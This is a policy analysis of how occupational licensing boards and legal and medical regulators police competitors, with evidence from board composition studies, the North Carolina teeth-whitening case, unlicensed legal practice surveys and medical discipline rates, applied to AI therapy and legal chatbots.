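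The predictions differ most when the product improves. A board that wants to protect the public should lose interest in Tarnwell as the evidence of its safety grows, but one that wants to protect psychologists should become more hostile, because a better chatbot takes more of their clients.

The theories also differ on psychologists who use Tarnwell themselves. A cartel would let its members use the tool to see more clients and would object only when the company sells it directly to the public. It would also like a rule that a licensed person must review every conversation, even if the review catches no errors, because the rule creates paid work. Similarly, many states let a dentist employ no more than two hygienists, which Edlin and Haw argue raises the demand for dentists. A protective board might want human review too, but it should be willing to test whether review works.

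The theories agree about false credentials, because a chatbot that invents a licence number both misleads its users and devalues the licences of real psychologists. A state could be acting to protect either group, so the cases that are easiest for it to win are the least useful evidence of its motives.

### Who sits on the boards

Until 2017 nobody had counted how many boards practitioners control. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, surveyed the statutes behind all 1,790 state licensing boards and recorded who must sit on each. She classed a board as dominated if the law requires a majority of its members to hold a licence that the board issues, so a doctor on an acupuncture board did not count towards the majority. She left out state bars and schemes that protect only a title.

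By this definition, practitioners dominate 1,515 boards, or 85 percent. Some boards license several occupations whose interests conflict, such as dentists and dental hygienists. If the majority must come from a single occupation, the total falls to 1,239 boards, or 69 percent.

Practitioners often have more control than the statutes require. Allensworth read hundreds of sets of minutes from more than 80 boards and found that the empty seats were disproportionately those reserved for the public. Connecticut's board for shorthand reporters had left a public seat vacant for five years. New Jersey's court reporting board is supposed to have six members without a professional majority, but professionals were in the majority for every decision it made from 2014 until her study. At some meetings only two members were present, both court reporters. In South Carolina, the public member of the dental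 board is not allowed to vote on licensing examinations. These boards were not a random sample, and many others publish no minutes, so the examples cannot show how common the problem is.

The 85 percent figure also counts a board of shorthand reporters the same as a medical board. It measures who has the opportunity to favour the profession, not how often they do so. It doesn't cover the enforcers of every AI law, since Illinois and Nevada gave state agencies the main role in policing therapy chatbots.

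A trade association may also decide which practitioners get onto a board. Slivinski (2022), in *Choosing the Gatekeepers*, examined 17 occupations that every state licenses. The report comes from the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that sues governments and campaigns for looser licensing. Slivinski counted cases where the governor must fill the professional seats from an association's list or appoint the winners of an election among licence holders, and excluded laws that only let the governor consult the association.

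There were 96 such cases out of a possible 850 (17 occupations in 50 states), so the associations control about 11 percent. The method is clear and the count seems fair, but the group's description of boards as "hand-picked by private industry" applies to only a minority of them. Psychologists are among the occupations with the most cases, at nine states. In those states, a psychologists' association might lobby for a ban on therapy chatbots and also choose the candidates for the board that enforces it.

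### What Allensworth saw in Tennessee

Allensworth spent four years attending board meetings in Tennessee and, according to Freakonomics Radio, interviewed more than 180 people across 28 professions. In *The Licensing Racket*, Allensworth (2025) concludes that boards shield insiders from competition and overlook their misconduct, and that even boards willing to investigate serious cases lack the resources to do so.

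In an interview on *Short Circuit 363* (2025), a podcast from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, Allensworth described most board members as honest people who cared about the public, though she had expected to find villains. Many also held posts in their professional association and told her that they "changed hats" when they sat on the board, but she did not see them succeed. When staff proposed making it slightly easier to become an alcohol and drug abuse counsellor, one member worried about counsellors' pay, although Tennessee had 400 of these counsellors and about 70,000 people with opioid use disorder.

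The alarm installers' board was harsh with outsiders. A handyman had installed a camera system from a discount store for a neighbour and advertised the service on his business card. Staff told the board that he had done it once, had not known about the rule and would not do it again. The board insisted on the maximum fine, and he paid $1,000.

The same board told an AI start-up to get a licence, according to Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). Edge AI's software recognised faces so that schools and hospitals could keep out known sex offenders, which the board thought was close enough to installing alarms to need a licence. The founder said that the months this would have taken let competitors catch up and effectively ended the business. The board apparently stopped him without asking whether the software was accurate, even though an error could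 lead a school to turn away the wrong parent.

Boards treated doctors accused of misconduct much more gently. At the first meeting Allensworth attended, the medical board returned the licence of a doctor who had traded drugs for sex with 11 patients. Much of the hearing was about how to require a chaperone without alerting future patients. Board members who had worried about safety when they discussed entry requirements were now concerned about wasting a doctor's expensive training. They saw someone who had started out much like them, but they had no personal connection to the doctor, so Allensworth avoids the word "corruption".

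Money explains some of this leniency. Licence fees pay the investigators' salaries, and the doctors on the board want to keep fees low for other doctors. The medical board met for two days every two months and could spare only one day of each meeting for trials, so a five-day trial would take most of a year. Taking a licence from a doctor with a good lawyer takes months, while fining a handyman who admits everything takes a few minutes.

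An AI vendor is an outsider like the handyman but can afford better lawyers than the doctor. Tennessee's example suggests that a board would want to treat Tarnwell's maker harshly but would struggle to do so, while a small start-up like Edge AI would give in. But this is one scholar's account of one state, and she chose which cases to include. The alarm board no longer exists because Tennessee has stopped licensing installers.

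A comparison in Tennessee suggests that practitioner control leads to heavier regulation. Funeral directors regulate funeral services through a board, while a state official runs the programme for cemeteries and cremation. Allensworth found the board's rules much more onerous. The trades are similar but not identical, so differences in the work may explain some of the gap.

### Licensing, prices and quality

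If licensing mainly protects customers, stricter rules should produce better service. Farronato and colleagues tested this on a large American website where people request home repairs and tradespeople reply with quotes. The data covered more than a million requests over at least eight months.

The researchers first asked whether customers care about licences. A tradesperson could upload proof of a licence, but the website took a median of six days to check it before displaying a badge. The delay was close to random, so the researchers could compare the same person's success just before and just after the badge appeared. The badge made no statistically significant difference to the chance of getting hired, but a first customer review raised it immediately. In a separate survey of 5,219 people who had recently hired someone for work on their home, fewer than one percent listed licensing among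 their top three reasons for choosing that person.

Licensing could still improve quality by keeping bad workers out of the market, even if customers ignore it. To check, the researchers combined each state's fees, examinations, training and experience requirements for an occupation into a single score. They then estimated the relationship between this score and several outcomes:

outcome = β × licensing score + effects of postcode, type of job and month + details of the request

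The coefficient β measures how the outcome changes when the score rises by one point, among otherwise similar requests. One standard deviation is 1.78 points, roughly the difference between Oregon's requirements for pest controllers and Rhode Island's for plumbers. An increase of that size was associated with 2.2 percent fewer quotes per request, 3.9 percent higher quoted prices and 3.2 percent higher final prices. Customers were no more likely to give five stars or to use the website again. The journal version by Farronato and colleagues (2024) reaches the same conclusions and adds some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes.

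*Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?* (Blair and Fisher, 2022) analysed 21 million observations from another home-services website. It found that tradespeople accepted fewer potential customers where the work required a licence, so some people's searches were more likely to fail. Farronato and colleagues list earlier studies of electricians, dentists, accountants and physicians, which found that stricter rules did not improve quality or even reduced it. Quality did improve for teachers, but mainly in high-income areas.

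These results count against the idea that tougher entry rules generally help customers, but they offer little guidance on whether a state should let Tarnwell practise. The researchers excluded occupations in states that did not license them, so they compared strict licensing with lenient licensing, not with no licensing. They also measured only the requirements for getting a licence, whereas a board that acts against a chatbot is enforcing the limits on who may practise, which has separate effects.

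The quality measures are a bigger problem. Homeowners can see whether a plumber has fixed a dripping tap, but a Tarnwell user may give five stars to a conversation that reinforced a delusion. Farronato and colleagues warn that their data could miss rare but serious mistakes and dangers that customers cannot see, which are the main worries about medical and therapy chatbots. A fault in a model can also reach every user on the same day, whereas a plumber's mistake affects one house.

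### The teeth-whitening case

Evidence of a board's motives usually comes from meetings that few outsiders attend. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* is unusual because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, collected the evidence and tested it at trial. Rosch sets out the facts in the commission's opinion, *In the Matter of The North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*.

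North Carolina's dental board had eight members: six practising dentists elected by other dentists, one hygienist and one member of the public. From about 2003, salons and mall kiosks began to whiten teeth for much less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board. Many of these dentists and many board members earned money from whitening. The complaints often mentioned the competitors' low prices but rarely mentioned possible harm to customers.

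From 2006 the board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters to 29 providers and manufacturers. From 2007 it sent some without any investigation. Some letters were headed "Notice and Order to Cease and Desist", although state law gave the board no power to order anyone outside the profession to stop. The board could only ask a court for an injunction or refer the matter to a prosecutor. It also wrote to mall operators, urging them not to rent space to whitening kiosks. The public member and the hygienist took no part in the investigations, although they had the right to.

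The letters led many providers to close and some malls to cancel leases. Some providers closed partly because they believed the letters had the force of law. The FTC brought a complaint in 2010 and concluded that the board had illegally excluded competitors. The board appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which found substantial evidence for the FTC's findings and denied the appeal, according to Justia's *The NC State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2013).

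The board's main defence was that it was immune from federal antitrust law, which the Supreme Court ruled in 1943 does not apply to a state's own decisions. Private parties who carry out state policy can share this immunity if they pass two tests the court set in 1980: the state must have clearly expressed a policy of limiting competition, and it must actively supervise what they do. In 1985 the court excused cities from the supervision test because a city was unlikely to join a private price-fixing scheme. The dental board argued that it was a state agency and deserved the same treatment.

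The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, on 25 February 2015. In Allensworth's account of the ruling, the board's official status did not matter because its members had a financial interest in the market they regulated. A board needs supervision if a "controlling number" of its decision-makers are active in the occupation, and North Carolina's board did not claim to have been supervised. Justice Anthony Kennedy noted that the state's law did not say whether teeth whitening counted as dentistry, according to the ABA Journal's *SCOTUS smiles on nondentist teeth whiteners, allows antitrust action against dentistry board*. Boards face a similar gap when they apply a practice act from the 1980s to a chatbot.

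State officials actively supervise a board only if they can veto its decisions and actually review them, in substance as well as procedure. The court otherwise left the standard flexible, and by 2017 it had never approved any state's system.

The ruling removed the automatic immunity of practitioner-controlled boards. It did not make the boards illegal, though Slivinski writes as if it had, and anyone who sues must still prove that a board restrained competition unlawfully. The FTC did not object to the board's power to go to court. A psychology board that wants to stop Tarnwell is therefore safer asking a judge for an injunction than sending letters that look like orders. California requires a department director to approve injunction requests under its AI title law, and this may also help, provided the director really examines them.

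### How states responded

By 2017 competitors and practitioners had filed more than a dozen antitrust suits against boards, including one by a telemedicine company. Georgia responded quickly with a law that gives the governor the power and duty to review boards' decisions. But Slivinski reported in 2022 that very few states had changed the structure or oversight of their boards to comply.

The ruling has had some effect inside the boards. Allensworth watched lawyers stop members from acting by reminding them of the dental case, which boards call "the case that shall not be named". But she thinks antitrust suits would succeed against very little of the bad regulation she saw. Boards can also ask the legislature to pass the restriction they want, and antitrust law does not apply to legislatures. This is how the counsellors' training requirement rose from 1,500 hours to 3,000 and then 6,000.

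An AI company could use the same ruling against a board that has good reasons to act. A business that wins an antitrust suit can recover three times its losses, and Allensworth argues that board members without immunity could be personally liable. A volunteer psychologist on a board might hesitate to sign a letter to a company with billions of dollars in revenue, even about a chatbot that encourages self-harm. A lawsuit from a mall kiosk is a much weaker threat. The antitrust rules may therefore protect large vendors better than small ones, which is bad if large vendors' products reach the most people.

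### The case for boards

Boards do have knowledge that other regulators lack. A civil servant can check whether Tarnwell claims a false licence, but it takes a clinician to judge whether its reply to a suicidal user was dangerous. But clinicians don't need a majority of votes to provide that knowledge. Agencies can hire psychologists as advisers or expert witnesses, just as California's medical board pays doctors to review cases.

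Allensworth adds that practitioners know their profession but usually know little about regulation. In her experience, the lawyers and other staff often understood the consequences of a decision better than the board members did. She would give officials the main role, or at least make practitioners a minority on each board. England, where doctors do not fully control their regulator, offers some support for this. She found the English regulator's disciplinary decisions more reasonable than Tennessee's, though the two countries' health systems differ so much that other explanations are possible.

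A legislature can also create a board without spending any tax money, because the members are mostly volunteers and licence fees cover the costs. Some legislators told Allensworth that they regarded this as small government. She replied that customers pay through higher prices and that weak discipline does harm. The low budget is a handicap in AI cases, because testing a chatbot properly and fighting its maker in court could cost more than a small board collects in a year, and practitioners may reasonably ask why their fees should pay for it.

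Public members could restrain the practitioners on a board, but only if governors fill the seats and the members have enough time and knowledge to disagree. The public member of North Carolina's dental board stayed out of its teeth-whitening investigations. An AI case might suit public members better than most board business, because someone who has used a chatbot can read a transcript and judge what the user was promised.

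### If officials favour the vendors

Moving power from practitioners to state officials removes one conflict of interest but may introduce another. Allensworth accepts that professions could still capture a government department, though she expects it to be harder. AI companies could also try to capture it. Stigler's reasoning largely applies to them, because a few companies would gain a great deal from permission to offer medical or legal services, while the possible harm is spread across many users who don't know one another. Technology firms already lobby over the wording of state chatbot laws.

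Officials have reasons to be lenient with AI vendors. A governor may want to attract AI companies, and a department that has publicly approved a product may not want to announce that the product failed. Officials may also depend on the vendor for the data they need to judge the product's safety. Active supervision can make this worse, because officials who can veto a board's protectionist cases can also veto its justified ones. These are predictions from the theory, and evidence for them would have to come from how states treat the vendors they have approved.

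Practitioners are a useful check on AI products. A psychologist who treats someone after a bad experience with Tarnwell may be the only person who knows that the chatbot contributed to the harm. Psychologists also have an incentive to report the problem, even if some of it is financial. A state that ignored every complaint from a competitor would lose some of its best sources of information.

### Signs of protection, protectionism and lack of resources

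A board that does little about AI may be protecting nobody, or it may have no money. The following signs can help distinguish between these explanations.

| What to check | Protecting the public | Protecting the profession | Lack of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who complained | Users, their families, treating clinicians, or state investigators | Rival practitioners or their association, often mentioning price | Anyone; many complaints get no reply |
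| Evidence of harm | Injuries, or tests that reveal a serious risk | Lost business, or only the lack of a licence | Nobody has looked |
| Insiders who use the same tool | Same limits and similar penalties | Insiders may use it and outsiders may not | Little action against either |
| Choice of target | The most dangerous products | The closest competitors | The easiest cases, often small firms |
| Response to a safer version | The board reconsiders | The board continues | Nobody checks |

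The source of a complaint is easy to record but can be misleading, because users often cannot recognise bad advice and a rival may be the first to notice a real danger. The content of the complaint is more informative. The dentists' letters were suspicious because they focused on prices and seldom mentioned an injured customer. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, Pennsylvania's lawsuit over a Character.AI chatbot relies on a conversation that a state investigator had with it. That makes simple protectionism less likely, though an investigator may also be following up a competitor's tip.

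Evidence of harm needs a similar allowance, because a protective board does not have to wait until a patient is injured. But it should be able to explain what harm it fears and how likely that harm is. It might send Tarnwell 200 messages from simulated users in crisis and count the dangerous replies. A board that refuses to look at such results, whether from its own tests or the company's, is probably not concerned mainly with safety.

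The treatment of insiders is the most useful sign because the product is the same. Suppose a psychologist gives clients access to Tarnwell between sessions and never reads the conversations, while the company sells the same service directly. Illinois law forbids both. If the state fines the company and ignores the psychologist, the psychologist's clients still face the same risk, and the state has penalized only a competitor. Treating the two differently would be fair if the psychologist monitored the conversations and stepped in when they went wrong. It might also be fair if the company had a hundred thousand users and the psychologist had thirty.

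Lack of resources can look like protectionism. A board with one investigator will rely on complaints, and organised practitioners are good at filing them. It will also prefer to pursue small firms that give in rather than large ones that fight. Lack of resources does not explain the conduct of North Carolina's dental board, which wrote to 11 mall operators and persuaded the cosmetology board to publish a warning. For most boards, a single case will not show whether the cause was protectionism or lack of resources. The complaints a board dropped are as important as the ones it pursued, because they show whether it had stronger evidence against a more dangerous product and did not act.

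## Surveys and records of enforcement against unlicensed legal help

Law has the best data on how a profession polices people without a license. Researchers have asked enforcement officials who complains to them and how often they see harm, and some states publish complaint figures and the names of people they have warned. Very little of this data concerns AI, but the same offices would have to deal with a chatbot that drafts wills or responses to eviction suits.

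*Protecting the Profession or the Public?* (2014), by Deborah Rhode and Lucy Ricca, reports the broadest survey. In the summer of 2013, they emailed and telephoned enforcement officials across the country and received answers from 47 bodies in 42 states and the District of Columbia. Officials gave estimates where their body kept no statistics, and the questions about complaints drew between 31 and 37 answers. Rhode and Ricca also read 103 court decisions from the previous ten years on unlicensed practice by nonlawyers. Rhode, a Stanford law professor, became interested in the subject in the 1970s as an intern at a legal aid office, when the local bar association threatened to file charges of unlicensed practice over the office's do-it-yourself divorce kit.

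### Who complains

In 42 percent of jurisdictions, lawyers made at least half of the complaints. Clients and other consumers made more than half in only 26 percent. The remaining complaints came from judges, consumer protection agencies, immigration officials and a few other sources. The general counsel of the Utah State Bar said that lawyers saw nonlawyers' advertisements and reported them because they felt the nonlawyers were "taking work away from them".

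Complaints largely determine which cases an office takes up. Only 38 percent of jurisdictions would investigate without a complaint, and a third of those did so in more than ten cases a year.

Consumers had a larger role in 2013 than in 1979, the year covered by Rhode's earlier survey. For 1979, bar officials reported 1,188 investigations, inquiries and complaints, of which only 2 percent came from a customer and involved a specific injury. In 2013, 71 percent of jurisdictions attributed at least a quarter of their complaints to consumers. The surveys measured different things, so the size of the change cannot be calculated from them.

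Lawyers still supply many of the complaints. In Oklahoma, judges and licensed lawyers made more than 40 percent of them in 2025, according to the Oklahoma Bar Journal (2026). But that figure combines two groups with different motives. Lawyers may lose clients to unlicensed competitors. Judges have no such financial stake, but they have to deal with the bad paperwork.

### How often officials and courts see harm

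In a survey of officials who worked on unlicensed legal practice, 69 percent could not recall a single serious injury from it in the past year. Yet 84 percent considered unlicensed practice a threat to the public, and 78 percent considered it a threat to lawyers. Almost everyone who did recall an injury described immigration fraud. These officials had good reason to remember a serious case, which makes the 69 percent figure more telling. But the figure reflects only what they had heard about and could remember, so it is not an injury rate.

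Officials disagreed about whether harm should matter. The head of New Hampshire's consumer protection bureau knew of no cases where unlicensed help had done harm, and knew of some where it had been useful. An official in Missouri didn't know how often it went wrong, but had seen court papers by nonlawyers that were as good as those by lawyers. The deputy counsel of the North Carolina State Bar said that unlicensed providers are by definition not legitimate. A regulator who takes that view doesn't need to find out whether a legal chatbot gives good advice. Virginia's bar had not been able to prove that nonlawyers harmed anyone by preparing routine documents, but it maintained that online services such as LegalZoom were practising law.

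Judges rarely examined harm either. Courts mentioned protecting the public in 56 percent of the 103 decisions, but analysed whether the conduct had caused or could cause harm in only 25 percent. They considered whether the service met a public need in 11 percent. The Ohio Supreme Court has held that evidence of actual harm is unnecessary because the rule exists to prevent harm. That position is reasonable for an unlicensed surgeon, but it is harder to defend for a service that thousands of people have already used, because a court could look at what happened to them.

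California's records have the same gap. In 2022 the National Center for Access to Justice, a research group at Fordham Law School, published a study of enforcement in the state. The State Bar of California had sent 280 cease-and-desist letters in 2019 and 2020, but the researchers found no record of how often the targets had caused harm. They approached 76 recipients and interviewed 13.

Those 13 interviews probably make the recipients look more harmless than they were. People who believe the bar treated them unfairly have more reason to talk to a researcher than con artists do, and con artists may have used false names that make them hard to find. The State Bar of California's *Recent UPL Violations* explains that the bar sends a letter when it finds an isolated instance, and may go to court over repeated violations. If it followed that policy in 2019 and 2020, the worst offenders were also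 less likely to be on the list the researchers used. A smaller bias may run in the other direction, because someone who closed a useful business after the letter and moved away would be hard to find. The lack of harm records is better evidence than the interviews, because it does not depend on who agreed to talk.

### What happens to a complaint

The number of complaints in the 2013 survey ranged from "a handful" a year in Alaska to about 520 in Los Angeles County. Twenty-two percent of jurisdictions received ten or fewer. Almost half of respondents settled most or nearly all of their cases informally, usually with a warning or a cease-and-desist letter, and 88 percent had no more than ten court proceedings a year. In a 2012 American Bar Association survey, nine jurisdictions reported that enforcement was inactive or nonexistent.

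Three-quarters of Rhode and Ricca's respondents believed they stopped the unlicensed practice in at least three-quarters of cases. These enforcers were assessing their own work, and few offices check what happens after they send a letter. The Daily Journal's *State Bar accuses Livermore legal assistant of practicing law without license* reports that the State Bar of California sent a woman a cease-and-desist notice in August 2022. Eleven months later, a court commissioner noticed her address on several documents in a landlord-tenant case, looked her up on the bar's website and found the notice. The bar also received a complaint from a tenant, who said the woman was working for the tenant's landlord.

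Rhode and Ricca asked officials what would make enforcement more effective, and the most common answer was more resources. Missouri's representative said that Florida's budget for policing unlicensed practice was larger than her office's entire budget. Many officials also wanted tougher penalties, because some bars could ask a court only for an injunction. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, but counsel to the New York State Bar Association said that prosecutors would never make such cases a high priority without real harm. The California study counted eight criminal prosecutions in ten years.

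The Oklahoma Bar Journal reports that the state's bar received 22 requests for investigation in 2025 and took formal action in eight matters. Formal action includes lawsuits, referrals to other agencies, and cease-and-desist letters, so the figure does not show how many cases reached a court. The bar closed ten more matters after the person corrected the problem. Most of the requests concerned nonlawyers who presented themselves as having specific legal training. These resemble the false-credential cases that are easiest to bring against chatbots.

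The Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which works for the state supreme court, publishes a longer record. Under the agreements in the table, the person promises to stop the unlicensed work, refund fees and make restitution. In formal proceedings, the office seeks an injunction from the supreme court or a finding of contempt.

| Year | Complaints | Agreements | Formal proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
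| 2018 | 61 | 5 | 7 |
| 2019 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| 2020 | 63 | 6 | 7 |
| 2021 | 75 | 4 | 3 |
| 2022 | 76 | 2 | 5 |
| 2023 | 85 | 0 | 3 |
| 2024 | 93 | 2 | 3 |
| 2025 | 125 | 2 | 13 |

Complaints doubled in seven years, but formal proceedings did not keep pace until 2025, when they rose from three to 13. Over the whole period, the office received 648 complaints and reached 26 agreements and 51 formal proceedings, or roughly one agreement or proceeding for every eight complaints. Some cases carry over between years, so the figures for a single year don't match exactly. The office dismissed 13 matters in 2025 after an investigation, and others ended at the initial review.

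Even an active office like Colorado's is small. Its trial division has nine lawyers and five investigators, and unlicensed practice is a secondary part of their work. In 2025 they also had 363 discipline cases against licence holders, including cases carried over from 2024. Licence fees pay for both kinds of work, so Colorado's lawyers fund the policing of their unlicensed competitors, much as Florida's health professionals do.

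### The AI vendor on California's list

California's bar publishes the names of people and businesses that receive its letters. The lists for 7 January to 6 March and 7 May to 31 July 2026 contain 81 entries, or about four a week. The bar averaged fewer than three letters a week in 2019 and 2020, but the newer lists sometimes have several entries for one business, so the increase may be smaller than it appears.

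One recipient is clearly an AI vendor. On 22 May 2026, the State Bar of California sent a notice to Arpan Nanavati, doing business as Cimphony AI of San Francisco. The Deep Dive's *DoNotPay Part 2* reports that the company marketed itself as "a first of its kind AI law firm for startups". It claimed to handle incorporation papers, contracts, fundraising and stock options with AI agents running on a custom-trained model from the French company Mistral. A paralegal who tested the platform found several warning signs.

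Nanavati was promoting the company on social media by September 2024, about 20 months before the letter. The bar's list gives only a name, a place and a date, so it does not show what the company was accused of or who complained. The letter is a warning, not a finding that anyone broke the law. The case shows that a bar will write to an AI company, but not whether it acted to protect customers or lawyers.

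The letter also does not fit well with the bar's policy of sending letters for isolated instances and considering court action for repeated ones. Software that drafts a contract for one start-up will draft similar ones for others, so if drafting contracts is the violation, almost any AI vendor with more than a few customers is a repeat offender. The bar may have seen only one example or preferred to start with a warning.

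Nearly all the other names suggest older kinds of business. Ten entries appear to be for trademark or patent services, and nine are for businesses with "immigration" or "migration" in their names. Five of those nine are for people connected with a single operation, which appears under several law-firm names in the State Bar of California's July list. Other businesses offered help with evictions. The bar's letters from August to October 2025 went to a similar mix.

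No entry is for OpenAI, Google or another large AI company, although their assistants answer legal questions and draft documents for far more people than Cimphony could. But a company that uses AI would be easy to miss if its name didn't suggest it. Two notices sent on the same day as Cimphony's went to men doing business as Scrivnr, and the entries do not show whether Scrivnr uses AI.

### The case for enforcement

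Defenders of enforcement can point to immigration fraud, which does serious damage. Some unlicensed consultants exploit confusion over the title *notario*. In some Latin American countries a *notario* is a trained legal professional, while a notary public in the United States mainly witnesses signatures. Officials told Rhode and Ricca that, typically, an undocumented immigrant paid a substantial sum and got nothing in return. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office (2004) warned that false lawyers often took large payments, damaged their victims' legal rights and hit immigrant communities especially hard.

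Enforcement can stop some of these people. Colorado's office reports that it has shut down many immigration consulting businesses. In California, the Daily Journal's *State Bar seizes West Covina man's business for unauthorized practice of law* (2025) describes a man who advertised in a Spanish-language outlet as an eviction lawyer with more than 41 years in practice. A customer could not easily have discovered the deception from the advertisement, so here a licensing rule gives people protection they can't provide for themselves.

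Complaint figures understate harm, partly because undocumented victims are often unwilling to approach the authorities. Officials named immigration as the main source of injury, but it accounted for only 3 percent of the court decisions that Rhode and Ricca read. Prosecutors may have charged some offenders with fraud or theft instead of unlicensed practice. Some legal mistakes also take years to appear. A customer may die without learning that the will an unlicensed adviser prepared is defective.

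This is a good reason not to treat a lack of complaints as proof of safety, but it does not justify assuming that every unlicensed service is dangerous. Bars also have no count of the people who went without help because a cheap service closed, and those people are no more likely to complain. In a British study that Rhode and Ricca cite, nonlawyers who handled matters such as welfare benefits and housing generally got better results for low-income clients than lawyers did. The researchers found that specialisation predicted quality better than professional status did. The study looked at trained human advisers, so it does not show that chatbots are any good, but it does weaken the idea that a missing licence is reliable evidence of bad work.

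Lawyers' complaints can be correct whatever their motive. Utah's general counsel made this point about complaints from competitors, adding that complaints about advertising were a lower priority. Lawyers are also well placed to notice bad work because they read the other side's documents. If a nonlawyer misses a filing deadline and a tenant loses her home, the landlord's lawyer may understand what happened before the tenant does.

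Lawyers have more reason to report a service that takes their paying clients than a worse one used by people who could never afford a lawyer. Even if each complaint is accurate, an office that relies on them will spend its time on the less harmful service. It could correct for this by recording the harm in every case and looking for harmful services itself, which most offices in the 2013 survey did not do.

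### A complaint about a national AI company

An office that wanted to act against a legal chatbot could easily find a rule to cite. Courts in some states let form-preparation businesses do clerical work but bar them from telling customers where to file their papers or correcting even obvious errors. The Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *Understanding Unauthorized Practice of Law (“UPL”) Issues* (2026) lists interpreting the law as it may apply to another person's situation among the forbidden activities. A chatbot that did none of these forbidden things would be of little use to someone facing eviction. The same guidance warns that companies offering AI legal help "could be" practising without a licence, but adds that the office considers harm to consumers when deciding whether to prosecute. It refers readers to the office's non-prosecution policy.

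Finding the harm would be much harder. Suppose a chatbot gives legal help to a million Americans in a year and one user in 1,000 suffers a serious loss. If one in 100 of those 1,000 people complains to a state office, offices across the whole country will receive ten complaints. Colorado has less than 2 percent of the population, so its office would expect about one complaint every six years. The real rates are unknown and may be much higher, but harm that is widespread nationally can look like an isolated incident in each state.

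The usual warning signs would also be missing. In 39 percent of the decisions Rhode and Ricca reviewed, a nonlawyer had filed papers with a court or agency, and in others someone had appeared in court for another person. A chatbot's user files their own papers and attends their own hearing, which is generally legal. The judge may not know which product, if any, wrote the documents. Invented case citations might arouse suspicion, but a subtly wrong argument would look like an ordinary mistake by someone without a lawyer. Only 18 percent of the decisions specifically involved legal advice, though Rhode and Ricca thought the true share was probably higher.

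In 55 percent of the decisions, unlicensed practice came up in another civil or criminal case, with no enforcement action by a bar or other authority. A rival or an opponent may therefore raise the issue before any regulator does. The insurer Nippon Life has already sued OpenAI over legal help from ChatGPT. A private lawsuit can establish that a chatbot practised law, but the party bringing it chooses which facts to present and may settle before a judge rules.

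If an office brought its own case against a large AI company, the methods behind its high success rate might not work. A letter may be enough to close a one-person business, but a large company can afford to challenge the definition of legal practice and raise the free speech and Section 230 defences. Colorado's nine trial lawyers would have to answer these arguments while handling hundreds of discipline cases. The office could justify the effort if a product had harmed many people, but it would need evidence of that harm before it started.

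Pooling complaints across states would help enforcement offices spot patterns. If ten states each received one complaint about the same chatbot, each office would probably miss the pattern on its own. The offices would have to record which AI product was involved, but a person complaining about a bad court filing may not think to mention it.

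## Discipline figures and audits of health licensing boards

Health boards can be much larger than the offices that police unlicensed legal help. California's medical board had a budget of about $78 million in fiscal year 2024–25, while Colorado's legal regulators have nine trial lawyers and five investigators. Most of a health board's work concerns its own licence holders. It has their names and addresses, and hospitals and insurers must report many of their failings. A board that can't deal with dangerous doctors despite these advantages is unlikely to do better against an AI company.

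### Serious actions per 1,000 doctors

The consumer group Public Citizen ranks medical boards by how often they take serious action against doctors. For the latest ranking, Oshel and Steinbrook, in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, used the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database to which boards must report discipline. They counted actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, such as revoking, suspending or restricting a licence, or accepting its surrender during an investigation. They left out reprimands, and also probation, because they consider most of its conditions unenforceable. The rate is a three-year average:

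rate = (serious actions in 2021, 2022 and 2023 ÷ 3) ÷ doctors licensed in 2022 × 1,000

Ohio's board licensed 53,110 doctors and took 290 serious actions in the three years, a rate of 1.82 per 1,000 doctors a year. Neighbouring Indiana's board licensed 32,017 doctors and took 16 serious actions, a rate of 0.17. Ohio's rate was almost 11 times as high.

| Board | Rank out of 54 | Serious actions per year | Doctors licensed | Rate, 2021–23 | Rate, 2019–21 |
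|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 1 | 96.7 | 53,110 | 1.82 | 1.61 |
| Wisconsin | 3 | 48.0 | 32,165 | 1.49 | 1.23 |
| Illinois | 5 | 76.7 | 56,875 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| California (MDs only) | 24 | 113.3 | 155,684 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Pennsylvania (MDs only) | 52 | 14.3 | 55,824 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| Indiana | 54 | 5.3 | 32,017 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

California and Pennsylvania have separate boards for osteopathic doctors, who hold a DO degree instead of an MD. The ranking leaves out ten boards with fewer than 5,000 doctors because one extra case could change their rank a lot.

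Serious disciplinary actions by all 64 boards fell from 1,493 in 2019 to 1,196 in 2023. The national rate fell from 0.92 in 2019–21 to 0.81 in 2021–23, partly because the number of licensed doctors grew by almost 98,000. The pandemic may also have reduced complaints or slowed the boards' work.

Milder penalties are more common than serious ones. Michigan Medicine's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State* covers an older study in which Harris and Byhoff counted 3.75 actions of all kinds per 1,000 doctors a year, of which 1.15 were serious. A board that usually imposes probation or a reprimand may therefore take more disciplinary actions than its rank suggests.

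The most striking fall was in Pennsylvania, whose MD board reported 84 serious actions in 2017, 30 in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023. The state's osteopathic board also reported none in 2023, so some of the fall may be due to unreported actions. The state's medical board still sued the company behind Character.AI in 2026, so a low rate of action against doctors does not mean that a board will ignore AI companies.

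These figures measure how boards treat doctors, not unlicensed people or companies. A board could be lenient with doctors and harsh with outsiders, as Allensworth found in Tennessee.

### Weak enforcement or good doctors

Oshel and Steinbrook attribute the differences in states' rates to the boards, because they see no reason to think that doctors in one state are worse than those in another. That is probably too simple, since a low rate could mean that a state's doctors behave well, but differences between doctors are unlikely to explain an elevenfold gap between neighbouring states. Chance can't explain it either, because at the national rate Indiana would have taken about 78 serious actions in three years instead of 16.

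Some of the variation may arise because the rate counts everyone with a licence, including doctors who mainly work elsewhere. About 18 percent of California's active licence holders have addresses outside the state. Leaving them out would raise California's rate from 0.73 to at most about 0.89, which is still less than half of Ohio's. States also require different standards of proof, so a doctor might lose a licence in one state on evidence that would not be enough in another.

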